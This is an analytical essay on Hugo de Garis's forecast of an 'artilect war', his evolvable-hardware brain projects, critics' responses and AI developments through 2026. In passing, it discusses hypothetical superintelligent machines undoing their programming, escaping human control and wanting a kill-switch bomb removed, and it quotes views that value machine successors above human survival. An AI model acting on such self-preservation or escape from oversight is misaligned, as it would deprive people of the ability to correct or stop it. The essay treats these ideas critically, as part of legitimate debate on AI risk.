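For about ten years de Garis had presented the cases for and against building artilects without choosing between them. His friends told him it was hypocritical to expect humanity to take a side when he wouldn't, so he chose the Cosmists, who favour building them. But he says he is not 100 per cent Cosmist, because a pure Cosmist would get on with the work and warn nobody. He would be proud to be remembered as the father of the artificial brain, but he, whose second wife's mother was murdered by the Nazis at Auschwitz, was horrified by the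 idea of being remembered as the "father of gigadeath".

De Garis made his private view public in the February 2001 essay for the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website, where he wrote that the loss of the human species would matter less to him than artilects never being born. He valued the first true artilect at a trillion trillion trillion people. In the manuscript, however, he says he is not the kind of fanatic who could calmly give up a billion lives for one artilect, even though the essay values one artilect at far more than a billion lives.

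He also asks himself whether he would carry on if he were certain that billions of people would die as a result. His "cold Cosmist side" would, but the rest of him finds the idea repulsive. He leaves the question unanswered, concluding that he will have to learn to live with the dilemma, and continues the work.

De Garis wanted artilects built, but he wanted people to have a say first. He writes that his true goal is for humanity, "or at least" a portion of it, to become Cosmist and succeed. These wishes conflict if most people vote to stop, because that portion could then go ahead only by defying the majority.

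### Thirty or forty more years

De Garis defended continuing his work by arguing that it was too early to stop. He thought that machines of nearly human intelligence would take decades to develop, and that for the next 30 to 40 years robots would simply be useful, doing the boring, dirty and dangerous jobs and making everyone richer. He argued that humanity should be ready to decide whether to go on once robots threatened to become much smarter than people, so the discussion had to start early.

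This is a reasonable defence of his work in 2001. His team was evolving modules that could tell whether a line was moving up or down, and stopping would not have made anyone safer. He also thought other people would build artificial brains if he failed. But if his work made so little difference to the danger, the same is true of the benefits.

The argument works as a plan for later only if progress is slow after people notice it. De Garis thought the public and governments would need 5 to 10 years to react once household machines showed real signs of intelligence. He also expected progress to be exponential, which he illustrated with a series that starts at 0.1 and keeps doubling. The series reaches only 25.6 after eight doublings but exceeds 400,000 after 22.

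If people first take notice when machines reach 1 per cent of the human level on any given scale, it takes another 6.6 doublings to reach 100 per cent. That is less than seven years at one doubling a year, or about 13 years at one every two years. The public would spend most or all of this time just reacting. The decision also could not wait until machines had caught up with people, since de Garis says that an artilect of human intelligence "becomes a genius an hour later".

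Starting the debate decades in advance helps, but he expected that people who heard the warnings and saw no intelligent machines would think the researchers were crying wolf and learn to ignore them.

De Garis was in his mid-fifties and expected to live for another 30 to 40 years. He thought the work should continue for that same period, so by his own timetable he would never have to stop working on it.

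De Garis wants humanity to have the choice, but he does not say who would make it. He proposes no vote, no institution and no level of machine intelligence at which work should pause. One of his readers proposed stopping just short of the artilect and destroying any machine that recognised itself in a mirror. This test is definite but crude, because an engineer could probably build a harmless machine that passed it. De Garis replied that many Cosmists would call destroying such a machine murder, and that the reader underestimated the religious appeal of building gods. He did not explain why people couldn't build useful machines and stop there.

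The brain builders would have to make the first judgement, because they would see the progress first. De Garis says they have a moral duty to report it. But he also expected alarmed researchers to resign from military laboratories and leave the Cosmists in charge, so the researchers still there would see the danger best but be least inclined to report it.

Waiting would also make it harder to stop. De Garis predicted that brain building would be worth about a trillion dollars a year within 20 years, and he dreamed of national projects costing billions. He says the artilects' rise will "probably be inevitable" because of economic and military pressure, in the same essay in which he offers humanity the chance to stop them. Thirty years of useful robots would create much of that pressure. If people can choose, they can do so most easily before the industry exists. His main reason for warning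 them depends on their having that choice.

When Norm Nason (2007) later asked de Garis in an interview why he continued, he said that a strong Cosmist puts the creation of artilects above the survival of the human species and accepts the risk. He did not mention useful robots or the long time still available, as he had before. This answer is more consistent than the earlier defence, but it gives people who don't share that ranking no reason to let him carry on.

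### In front of the cameras

In 1997, Wired published two interviews with de Garis, "The Architect of Man's Demise" in August and "The Brain Builder" in December. By early 2001 he described himself as constantly in the media in the United States, Britain, France, Australia, Poland and elsewhere. He had already campaigned for men's liberation in the 1980s, appearing in the media more than 150 times in half a dozen countries, and had concluded that he was good at promoting an ideology. He thought a Hollywood blockbuster would be the best way to spread his ideas about artilects.

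In the spring of 2000 de Garis spent three weeks filming a ten-minute piece with the Discovery Channel. Bryan Moss (2000), a member of the same mailing list as den Otter, came across it on satellite television and copied de Garis's announcement of it to the list. The crew had filmed at a First World War cemetery in Ypres, at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War, and in bleak mountains in Spain. De Garis expected several hundred million viewers. The piece, as Moss described it, showed nuclear explosions, skulls and a ruined world, with de Garis looking serious beside his machine and agreeing that he was a sort of Frankenstein.

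De Garis finished filming in mid-April, but by his own account the machines did not work well enough for real evolution experiments until the middle of that year. The footage therefore showed the supposed ancestor of the artilects before it could reliably evolve a single module.

Publicity about the danger may have helped to fund the machine, though de Garis does not say that the warning won him a grant. He knew that he needed both attention and money, and his group had chosen the robot kitten partly with that in mind. The warning also advertised his work, since anyone who believed that brain building could end in gods had to believe that the CAM-Brain Machine was the start of something enormous. The Brussels government gave him a million dollars in the year of the film, but Starlab failed a year later despite the attention.

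Several countries had just called for a ban on human cloning research, and one of de Garis's readers, a former reporter, thought too many horror stories about robots might lead to a ban on AI. He also warned de Garis that journalists can bait a controversial figure into saying outrageous things. De Garis called this good advice. He wrote that he bends like a reed so that his work can continue, and that if public opinion became too negative he would "tone down a bit - perhaps". This is a serious weakness in a man who says he has a duty to warn, because he would consider softening the warning just when very negative public opinion suggested it was working.

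The Crypt Newsletter was ruder, calling him a "technoquack" who felt obliged to warn of a catastrophe because he was the one about to start it. It added that he was looking for a writer and a Hollywood agent, preferably before humanity was destroyed. De Garis admitted that this hurt. He replied that many of the physicists who built nuclear weapons had qualms only after the bombs fell, while he was having his beforehand, and he compared the role of brain builders to that of the physicist Leo Szilard. Szilard helped start the American bomb project, but in 1939 he had first urged his colleagues to keep their results on chain reactions secret, whereas de Garis published his results and looked for more customers.

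### Admirers and doubters

The early replies came mostly from people who liked advanced technology. The Extropians mailing list brought together people who hoped to overcome human limits, including death. On the day the first Wired interview appeared, the programmer Hal Finney summarised it for the list in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997). He compared the forecast with that of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who also expected intelligent machines to move into space. Moravec thought the machines would leave Earth alone for some time while their skills matured, but de Garis expected the Terrans to chase the Cosmists and try to destroy them. Finney did not say which of them was right, but he noted that de Garis was still working on a brain of a million neurons and had "a ways to go" before his machines took over.

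A week later, Anders Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Rifkin speaks in SCI AM*, compared the two camps to a division that Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, had drawn between people who want to preserve humanity and people who want it to evolve. Sandberg thought this was basically a difference in values, so rational discussion could not settle it. That supports de Garis's claim that people will divide, but not his claim that they will fight, since people with irreconcilable values often live in the same country. Sandberg's view is also only partly true of the Terrans, because their main fear is that artilects will kill everyone, and good evidence for or against that could change their minds.

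The warmest assessment of de Garis was a profile on Ben Goertzel's website. It calls the CAM-Brain Machine a huge boon to AI research and praises him for facing large moral questions when most of his colleagues stuck to narrow problems. It also calls him a "seething, bubbling mass of contradictions". Lanier and Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had also warned about technology while continuing to develop it, but unlike de Garis, they did not work directly on the things they warned about.

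The profile presents the war as much less convincing than the machine. According to the profile, another world war would probably be about religion, money and national pride, and the dispute over AI would be a large part of public life in the next century but mixed up with older quarrels. This is a good objection because de Garis's forecast requires two camps that cut across nations, yet he himself expects the United States and China to compete over robot soldiers. If they went to war over that, both countries would be building intelligent machines, and the Terrans in each would be a protest movement.

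De Garis also tried to interest Peter Singer, the Princeton philosopher, in writing a book on "artilect ethics". According to de Garis, Singer wrote in an email that he could not decide whether the ideas were those of a "total flake" or a "genius ahead of his time". The quoted remark contains no argument for or against the ideas, but de Garis presents it as a sign of how hard it was to be believed, even by someone with an open mind.

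The religious studies professor Robert Geraci, in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), describes *The Artilect War* as a religious apocalypse. Much of the evidence comes from de Garis himself, who calls Cosmism a religion and artilects gods, and expects a final battle between two camps. The comparison is imperfect, because an apocalypse usually promises to save the faithful, and de Garis expects his own grandchildren to die. A religious form does not make a forecast false, but it does suggest why he finds a war between two sides so natural and has so little interest in people who would accept a compromise.

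### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil published de Garis's essay but expected a different future. The two men discussed their views in *Human v2.0*, a BBC Horizon programme. *i robot*, a newspaper-style profile of Kurzweil, gives his view that by the middle of the century people will be able to keep up with machines only by merging with them. If he is right, people will not have to choose between themselves and the artilects. De Garis replied, as he did to everyone who mentioned Cyborgs, that people would never all merge at the same speed.

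Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading, was even harder to place in either camp. The documentary *Building Gods* presented his views alongside de Garis's. Warwick had warned in a 1997 book that machines might come to dominate people, so he shared the Terrans' fear. But in 1998 he had a chip implanted in his arm, and he wanted to go further, for which de Garis's Terrans would have hated him.

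### The Grown-Ups Team

By 1999, de Garis's website invited visitors to join a Cosmist or a Terran team, and den Otter noticed that de Garis seemed to be in charge of both. Spike Jones, another member of the list, asked which team he should join if he thought that artilects were extremely dangerous but impossible to stop forever, and that responsible people would therefore have to develop them carefully.

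Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), who later became one of the best-known writers on the risks of AI, replied "Probably the Grown-Ups Team" in *Re: Artilects & stuff*. He thought that AIs were very dangerous but less dangerous than humans. He also accused de Garis of imagining that the two camps would settle the matter in a planetary debating match instead of by war or political power. The accusation is wrong about the forecast, which includes a passage about billions of deaths that den Otter had quoted the day before. It fits de Garis's defence of his own work better, because that defence relies on a worldwide debate and a choice that everybody then respects.

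Yudkowsky (2000) was harsher after Moss wrote about the Discovery Channel film. He thought de Garis and Joy seemed to enjoy looking concerned on television, and he saw no sign that either was trying to prevent the disasters they predicted. Raising the alarm was at least an attempt to do something, whether or not de Garis enjoyed it. But Yudkowsky had a point about remedies, because de Garis spent years thinking of ways to avoid the war, rejected all of them, and did no research on how to make an artilect safe.

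De Garis thought that nobody could know or control what an artilect would want, so the only choice was whether to build it or ban it. When a reader suggested putting "respect for humanity" into the basic software of the first artilects, so that later generations would inherit it, he repeated his 1990 argument that further mutations could change whatever engineers had put in. He added that a smart enough artilect could undo the programming itself.

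His own machine is a counterexample to part of this. In the CAM-Brain Machine, mutation stopped when a module was finished, and the stored module stayed the same however often it ran. Engineers might not understand such a brain, but they could test it because it did not keep changing. The argument about mutation applies only if somebody lets the artilect go on evolving. An artilect that could undo its programming would also need a reason to do so, and one that cared about people would have a reason to leave that part of itself alone. The hard part is giving it that concern, and de Garis was right that nobody knew how.

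De Garis was also inconsistent about whether an artilect's motives are unknowable. He compared a human talking to an artilect with a rock talking to a human. Yet he predicted that an artilect would want a bomb removed from its body, and that artilects would run short of memory and want to rebuild themselves out of particles smaller than atoms to store more. Both predictions are based on what almost any goal requires. Finney defended this kind of reasoning in a debate about superhuman intelligence, collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). He argued that even if people are like ants beside such minds, they may be able to predict some of what those minds will do, as ants can with humans.

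The disagreement over motives was still going in 2012, when 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* reported his break with the movement. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, hoped to design AI that was friendly to people. The article left open whether the institute's goals were "delusional", but argued that building artilects without even trying to give them some basic rules would be foolish, even if the rules failed. This view fits neither of de Garis's two camps. His Terrans will accept only zero risk, so a safeguard that halves the danger is no use to them, and his Cosmists are willing to go ahead without one. People like Spike Jones, who expected the machines to come anyway, had good reason to want such a safeguard.

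### What was new in the warning

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, set out to list the significant new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe up to 1993. By that standard, the part of de Garis's early warning that concerned self-improving machines was not new, because I. J. Good had described the process in 1965. His prediction of a war between people is more distinctive, and in 2001 he believed he was the only person predicting that intelligent machines would probably lead to a major war. However, Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) had already described a civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" that killed half the population.

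De Garis had a small but documented influence on the Extropians list, where Sandberg and den Otter both used his term "Terran" to place themselves or others. Yudkowsky knew the forecast but dismissed it, and used nothing from it in his two posts. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, Bostrom defended a much more modest position. He argued that there was a substantial probability of machines outsmarting humans within 50 years, that this would matter enormously, and that people should therefore give it serious attention. De Garis would have agreed with the last two points but might have disputed the date, since in 2001 he doubted that artificial brains would reach the human level within 50 years.

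## 2001 to 2026: later brain building and how the forecasts have fared

De Garis started work at Utah State University on 10 September 2001, less than three months after Starlab closed, according to KurzweilAI's *AI researcher Hugo de Garis joins Utah State University Computer Science department* (2001). He planned to build brains for another 20 years and to produce a new machine with its own brain every five. On that schedule, the fifth machine would have been due in 2026. But he gave up the idea of a special machine within four years, and he retired in 2010, a year before his last project was due to end.

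### A brain for $3,000

Before leaving Japan, de Garis had written of a "CBM-2" that could handle a billion neurons. In Utah he wanted a neural model that evolved more easily than CoDi, and a Xilinx chip he expected to have 10 million logic gates. That chip would have had more gates than all 72 chips in the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM) combined, even at the higher estimate of 7.2 million.

In *Building a cheaper artificial brain*, de Garis, Ce and Batty (2005) propose replacing the $500,000 machine with equipment costing less than $3,000 in total: a PC, a small robot and a ready-made circuit board with a Xilinx chip of 3 million gates. The board evolves up to several tens of thousands of modules, one at a time, and copies the best circuit for each into the PC's memory. People then specify the connections between modules, and the PC runs the whole brain.

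De Garis and colleagues say that the PC could update every neuron in several tens of thousands of modules 25 times a second. The CBM had run each of 32,768 modules three times a second. The neural models differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but an ordinary PC could now apparently run a brain of the size that Korkin had built a special machine to run.

They concluded that almost any research group could afford an artificial brain. But labor would cost more than equipment. At half an hour per module, specifying 10,000 modules takes 5,000 hours, which would cost $100,000 even if the engineers earned only $20 an hour.

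The robot was supposed to find unexploded cluster bomblets and collect them in one place, a useful job whose success would be easy to measure. The robot was still a plan in 2005, and de Garis left for China the next year.

### Every chromosome at once

For a time in Utah, de Garis thought he could do without evolutionary computing. In the summer of 2002 he wrote, in a text that Broderick forwarded, that his group had discovered quantum algorithms that measured the fitness of all possible chromosomes simultaneously. An ordinary computer has to sample them, because there are 2ᴺ possible chromosomes of N bits. He predicted that quantum computing would "largely kill off" evolutionary computing, though he added that his opinions were still changing.

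A quantum computer can hold a combination of all 2ᴺ strings and calculate a score for each in one run, but reading the result gives only one string, chosen at random. In 1996 Lov Grover published a method that makes a good string more likely to come out. It has to repeat the calculation about as many times as the square root of the number of strings. Other researchers then proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better without information about how the scores are arranged.

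Grover's method works well for the five-bit example with the largest square, where it needs about four repetitions to search 32 strings. A CoDi chromosome has 91,008 bits, so the method would need roughly 2⁴⁵⁵⁰⁴ repetitions, a number with almost 13,700 digits. A full evolution run on the CBM took 60,000 tests. Evolution needs so few because it accepts any good circuit, not only the best, and builds on partial successes. If many circuits are good enough, the quantum search also becomes shorter, but it still cannot build on partial successes.

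There was also no machine to run it on. In December 2001, a team at IBM had used seven quantum bits to find the factors of 15. By 2005, de Garis and his colleagues in Utah were using a genetic algorithm again.

### The China-Brain Project

De Garis worked first at Wuhan University and then at Xiamen University, and in 2008 reported a grant of 3 million yuan (about $436,000) to build a brain of 15,000 modules in four years. By October the plan had grown. *The China-Brain Project*, a report by de Garis, Zhou and colleagues on the first six months, put the budget at 10.5 million yuan, the staff at about 20 and the brain at 10,000 to 50,000 modules. The brain would control NAO, a small humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran.

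The group replaced CoDi with Parcone, a model that could take in photographs. A colour picture of 60 by 60 pixels needs 10,800 inputs, three for each pixel. Fully connecting that many neurons would take more than 116 million weights, so Parcone lists only the connections each neuron has. Mutation can add or remove a connection or change a weight.

To test it, the group photographed six people from five angles each. They evolved a detector for one person using three photographs of that person and three each of two others. The detector then responded strongly to the remaining photographs of that person, though there were only two. De Garis and colleagues give no result for the three people whose photographs were not used to evolve the detector. A detector that could only distinguish one face from two others might have responded strongly to those three people as well.

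They also evolved detectors for shoes and mobile phones. The shoe detector rejected faces about 95 per cent of the time, and the face detector rejected shoes about as often. This was real progress from the moving line of 1998, but the detectors weren't accurate enough for a brain with thousands of them. If each of 1,000 detectors accepts 5 per cent of the things it should reject, about 50 will respond wrongly to each object the robot sees.

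The same 5 per cent error rate would have undermined the group's most interesting idea. They hoped to evolve modules in about a second, so that when no detector responded to an object, the robot could treat it as new and immediately evolve a detector for it. With only 100 detectors, and assuming their errors are independent, the chance that none would respond to a new object is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, so the robot would almost never recognise an object as new.

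De Garis had begun in 1990 by evolving a pair of walking legs. In Xiamen he gave up that approach because Aldebaran's software controlled the NAO robot's 25 motors well. The project's test of success was that a casual observer should feel that the robot "has a brain behind it". Using Aldebaran's software was sensible, but it weakened this test, because the software would have been responsible for any movements that impressed the observer.

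The group planned to connect about a dozen modules at the end of 2008, the kind of small system that the earlier project never reached. Systems of 10, 20, 50 and 100 modules would follow in the second year. To estimate how large a brain a PC could run, the group filled modules with about 1,000 made-up weights each and found that the PC could handle tens of thousands of modules. But a detector that used all 10,800 inputs would need at least ten times as many connections, so the PC could have run only about a tenth as many detectors of that size.

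In the summer of 2009 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was helping with the robot's language, spent four weeks in China and ran a summer school at the laboratory. Goertzel (2009), in *Will China Build AGI First?*, describes showing the robot to university officials while looking for more money. He insisted that the joint work be open source, and the university didn't object. He doesn't mention a working brain of any size.

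*The China Brain Project* (de Garis, Chen and Goertzel, 2011) describes a brain that was still unfinished and "will eventually contain" thousands of detectors and hundreds of decision modules. The decision modules were meant to choose a behaviour based partly on the robot's internal state, such as boredom or a low battery. De Garis had promoted evolvable hardware for nearly 20 years, but by then his group had moved evolution from reprogrammable chips back to software, running on a PC with Nvidia Tesla graphics processors.

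De Garis retired in 2010 and began recording free lectures on advanced mathematics and physics. Danaylov says in *Hugo de Garis on AI* (2012) that de Garis was also writing a book about his method for World Scientific. The bookseller Lehmanns lists that book, *Artificial Brains* (2027), as unavailable until about August 2027.

### The billion neurons arrive

Others reached the billion neurons that de Garis had promised for 2001. In 2009, IBM simulated a network of 1.6 billion neurons on a supercomputer, though it ran far more slowly than a brain. In 2024, Intel installed Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. The machine has room for 1.15 billion neurons and can update them faster than real neurons fire.

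Hala Point's 1.15 billion neurons are a capacity, as the CBM's 75 million were. The machine has 140,544 small processors, and the total assumes that each holds its maximum of 8,192 neurons, which it updates in turn. Nobody has connected these neurons into a mind, and Sandia wanted the machine for research on problems in physics and computer design.

China's Darwin Monkey, built by researchers at Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab, is larger, with room for about 2 billion neurons, roughly as many as a small monkey's brain is thought to need. *China Builds World’s Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer* (Pereira, 2025) describes it as simulating billions of neurons on about as much power as a household uses. The researchers have used it to simulate parts of animal brains and to run a language model.

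A newer kind of machine uses real neurons. In August 2026, the National University of Singapore, the data-centre company DayOne and the Australian company Cortical Labs switched on a rack of 20 units, each of which draws about 25 watts, according to Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives the total as 16 million human neurons, or 800,000 per unit, and says that the rack can do AI tasks energy-efficiently. Dividing power by neurons gives a less flattering picture:

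| Machine | Neurons | Power | Power per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM-Brain Machine, 1999 | 74.5 million stored, 1,152 running at a time | 1,500 watts | 20 microwatts per stored neuron |
| Hala Point, 2024 | 1.15 billion | 2,600 watts | 2.3 microwatts |
| Darwin Monkey, 2025 | 2 billion | 2,000 watts | 1 microwatt |
| Singapore rack, 2026 | 16 million | 500 watts | 31 microwatts |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 20 watts | 0.0002 microwatts |

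The rack uses about 30 times as much power per neuron as Darwin Monkey, partly because it has to keep its cells alive. A living neuron also does far more than a simulated one, so power per neuron is a poor guide to which machine is more useful. Neuron counts in general have the same problem, since a billion of de Garis's neurons, a billion of Intel's and a billion in an animal's brain are not equivalent.

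Some builders of brain-like machines now sell them for other purposes. Peddie (2026), in *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems*, reports that the Dresden company SpiNNcloud changed its name to Sparxity in October 2026. The company has built 70,000 SpiNNaker2 chips, each with 152 processors, and deployed 12 racks. It promotes the chips for skipping unneeded calculations in AI models, an idea their designers took from the brain, where a neuron does little work when it has no signal to send.

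A Chinese chip that stores data and calculates in the same place is closer to brain research. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, says it can model complex brain structures in real time. The comparison is with Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, and the advantage applies only to this kind of work, much as the CBM equalled 10,000 PCs only when running CoDi.

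Spaun, which researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada presented in 2012, came nearest to the brain de Garis had in mind, though it was much smaller. It had 2.5 million simulated neurons, divided into parts modelled on regions of the human brain. It looked at handwritten digits and answered by writing with a simulated arm. It could copy a drawing, recognise digits, count and do five other tasks without anyone rewiring it between tasks. Its designers worked out what each part should compute and then calculated the connection weights. So people could design a brain of many parts, at least for eight simple tasks, but they needed a theory of how the parts fitted together, which de Garis never had.

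### What worked instead

Today's strongest AI systems came from training very large networks by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that backpropagation makes possible. A genetic algorithm gets only one score from each test of a network, while backpropagation gets a correction for every weight in about the time of a few tests. This advantage grows with the size of the network.

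De Garis had a good reason to prefer evolution, since it doesn't need anyone to supply the right output. Later researchers found other ways to avoid that need. They can train a language model on any text by hiding the next word and using it as the right answer, so nobody has to label the billions of examples. Games can supply a score. *Countdown to Gigadeath*, a post from the JOEBOT newsletter, recalls the shock of AlphaZero, a 2017 program from Google's DeepMind that mastered Go and chess starting with only the rules. It played against itself, searched ahead for better moves than its network had suggested, and trained the network by gradient descent to prefer those moves.

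In 2012, soon after de Garis retired, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network of 650,000 neurons to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Training took less than a week on two graphics cards. The Xiamen laboratory had been using the same general kind of hardware, but planned to evolve thousands of detectors one at a time. The 2012 network learned all its categories together, so it also learned what distinguished each from the other 999, and nobody had to spend half an hour specifying a detector for an object such as a shoe.

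De Garis expected evolved neural networks to be largely black boxes to the people who built them. Networks trained by gradient descent are too, so the Terrans' worry about unpredictable machines applies to them almost unchanged.

Evolvable hardware is still used, but for smaller jobs, such as tuning the pulse-shaping circuit of 2024. Lukáš Sekanina's group in Brno, in the Czech Republic, has evolved multipliers that give slightly wrong answers but use less power, a worthwhile trade-off in some neural networks. These circuits are useful because engineers know exactly what a multiplier should do and can measure each candidate's error. The method works best when the job is small and clearly defined, as the CBM's simplest modules had suggested.

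### One bit per atom

De Garis expected engineers to store one bit on a single atom by about 2020. An IBM team achieved this in a narrow sense in 2017, using a holmium atom, but it needed a scanning tunneling microscope and a temperature close to absolute zero.

His forecast was about objects one could hold in the hand, and there it failed by a wide margin. A microSD card with 2 terabytes of memory holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits and takes up about 0.165 cubic centimetres. An apple-sized pile of 200 cubic centimetres would contain about 1,200 cards:

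1,200 × 1.6 × 10¹³ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁶ bits

De Garis had forecast 10²⁴, about 50 million times as many. If memory density doubled every two years, closing that gap would take another 51 years, so the apple would be possible in about 2077.

This matters less for the forecast of a war than it may seem to. De Garis assumed that intelligent machines would have to wait for atomic-scale hardware and for neuroscientists to explain the brain. Neither happened, but capable AI arrived anyway. In 2001 he thought machines would show the first signs of real intelligence no earlier than 2030. Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (2026) summarises an interview posted in June 2026 in which he was impressed by current systems and treated them almost as intellectual companions.

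So he was too optimistic about hardware and too pessimistic about software. The software error counts against his war forecast, because by his own reasoning there would be no artilect war if the climb to explosive growth took less than about five years. If the climb began when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, four of those years have passed. That starting point is debatable, and explosive growth may still be a long way off. But if progress keeps surprising people with its speed, the danger from the machines themselves becomes more urgent and a war between well-organised human camps less likely.

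### Cosmists and Terrans today

The forecast of military rivalry has held up well. *Countdown to Gigadeath* collects examples from several countries, including a 2021 paper in which Britain's Ministry of Defence put "human-machine teams" at the core of future military advantage. It also quotes Alex Karp, head of the American company Palantir, comparing advanced software for warfare to tactical nuclear weapons. These examples support de Garis's claim that fear of falling behind will sustain funding. They do not show that armies want artilects in his sense, because the machines in a human-machine team are supposed to obey a human.

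The post also suggests that de Garis may matter most for his influence on Chinese technology. It offers little evidence beyond the years he spent there, and says that nobody knows how much expertise he passed on. His laboratory taught a method that the successful systems did not use, so China might have ended up with much the same AI industry if he had never gone.

Some people do welcome machine successors. The post quotes Huang Tiejun, a leading figure at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, who told a conference that humans evolve too slowly and asked, "Why stop?" Huang thought that superintelligence would come sooner or later and that people needed it to solve their problems. In the West, the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement wants AI development to go at full speed. Giulio Prisco supports it in an interview in Prisco and Kazlev (2024), published in *Journal of Personal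 Cyberconsciousness*. He says that humanity's cosmic role will have been to give life to a superior species, and calls this "a beautiful destiny".

Prisco calls himself a cosmist, but he traces the word to Russian thinkers of about a century ago, such as the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. He also expects the machines to take people with them, by including copies of human minds, and wants e/acc to have "a human face". De Garis would have to class him as partly a Cosmist and partly a Cyborg. Prisco agrees with de Garis that superintelligence can't be controlled in the long run, but he concludes from this that people should relax, whereas de Garis concluded that they would fight over whether to build it.

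Fewer people call themselves Terrans. *Countdown to Gigadeath* uses both of de Garis's terms and is hostile to the Cosmists, but its author claims to be "somewhere between the doubters and true believers" and thinks an ordinary nuclear war is at least as likely as an artilect war. De Garis is also still undecided. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, he admires the cosmic grandeur of artilects, recognises the danger and doubts that anyone can guarantee control over machines that keep improving themselves.

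Public attention came about nine years later than de Garis expected. In 2012 Danaylov reported that de Garis believed films would make species dominance a mainstream subject by 2014. De Garis was advising on one film due in 2013, and Steven Spielberg was planning another, *Robopocalypse*, which Spielberg then postponed. Fear of AI became a mainstream political subject only after ChatGPT was released.

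Public opinion looks less evenly split than de Garis's lecture audiences were. AP-NORC's October 2026 poll report is titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, which fits his expectation that most people would lean towards the Terrans once the danger seemed real. But people who think AI is developing too fast may be happy for the work to continue more slowly, an option his show of hands did not include.

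Some opponents have organised. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for an international halt to the most powerful systems, and Stop AI has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees there to stay inside after a reported threat from someone previously linked to Stop AI. The group said it was committed to non-violence. De Garis predicted murders of company heads and arson at robot factories as the step before war, so threats should be taken seriously. But a threat by one person is much less than the two armed camps he predicted, and he did not expect the war until the second half of the century.

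### Builders who ask for delay

De Garis thought he was unusual in warning about his own work, but by 2026 many other people working on AI were doing the same. In July of that year, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were worried about the process de Garis described in 1989, in which machines help make better machines.

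De Garis had expected alarmed researchers to resign and leave the laboratories to the Cosmists. The signatories, who are among the first to see the progress, instead spoke up while they still had their jobs, though that doesn't prove they can change what their employers do.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

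Readers asked de Garis why he went on building something he considered so dangerous, and the same question applies to Amodei. Both men could answer that others would build it anyway. But Amodei, unlike de Garis, names an authority with the power to say no and ties the delay to a particular event. His plan is meant for people who want the benefits and think the danger can be reduced, a group that hardly appears in de Garis's argument for why war will come.

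The plan's weakness is that its 90-day wait is too short. De Garis thought governments and the public would need 5 to 10 years to react to real signs of machine intelligence. The wait gives evaluators time to test a model, but by itself it would still allow about four new generations a year. An American law would also leave Chinese laboratories free to continue, which is presumably why the letter calls for an international effort. Prisco argues against stopping at all because he thinks it would leave the technology to China and to terrorists.
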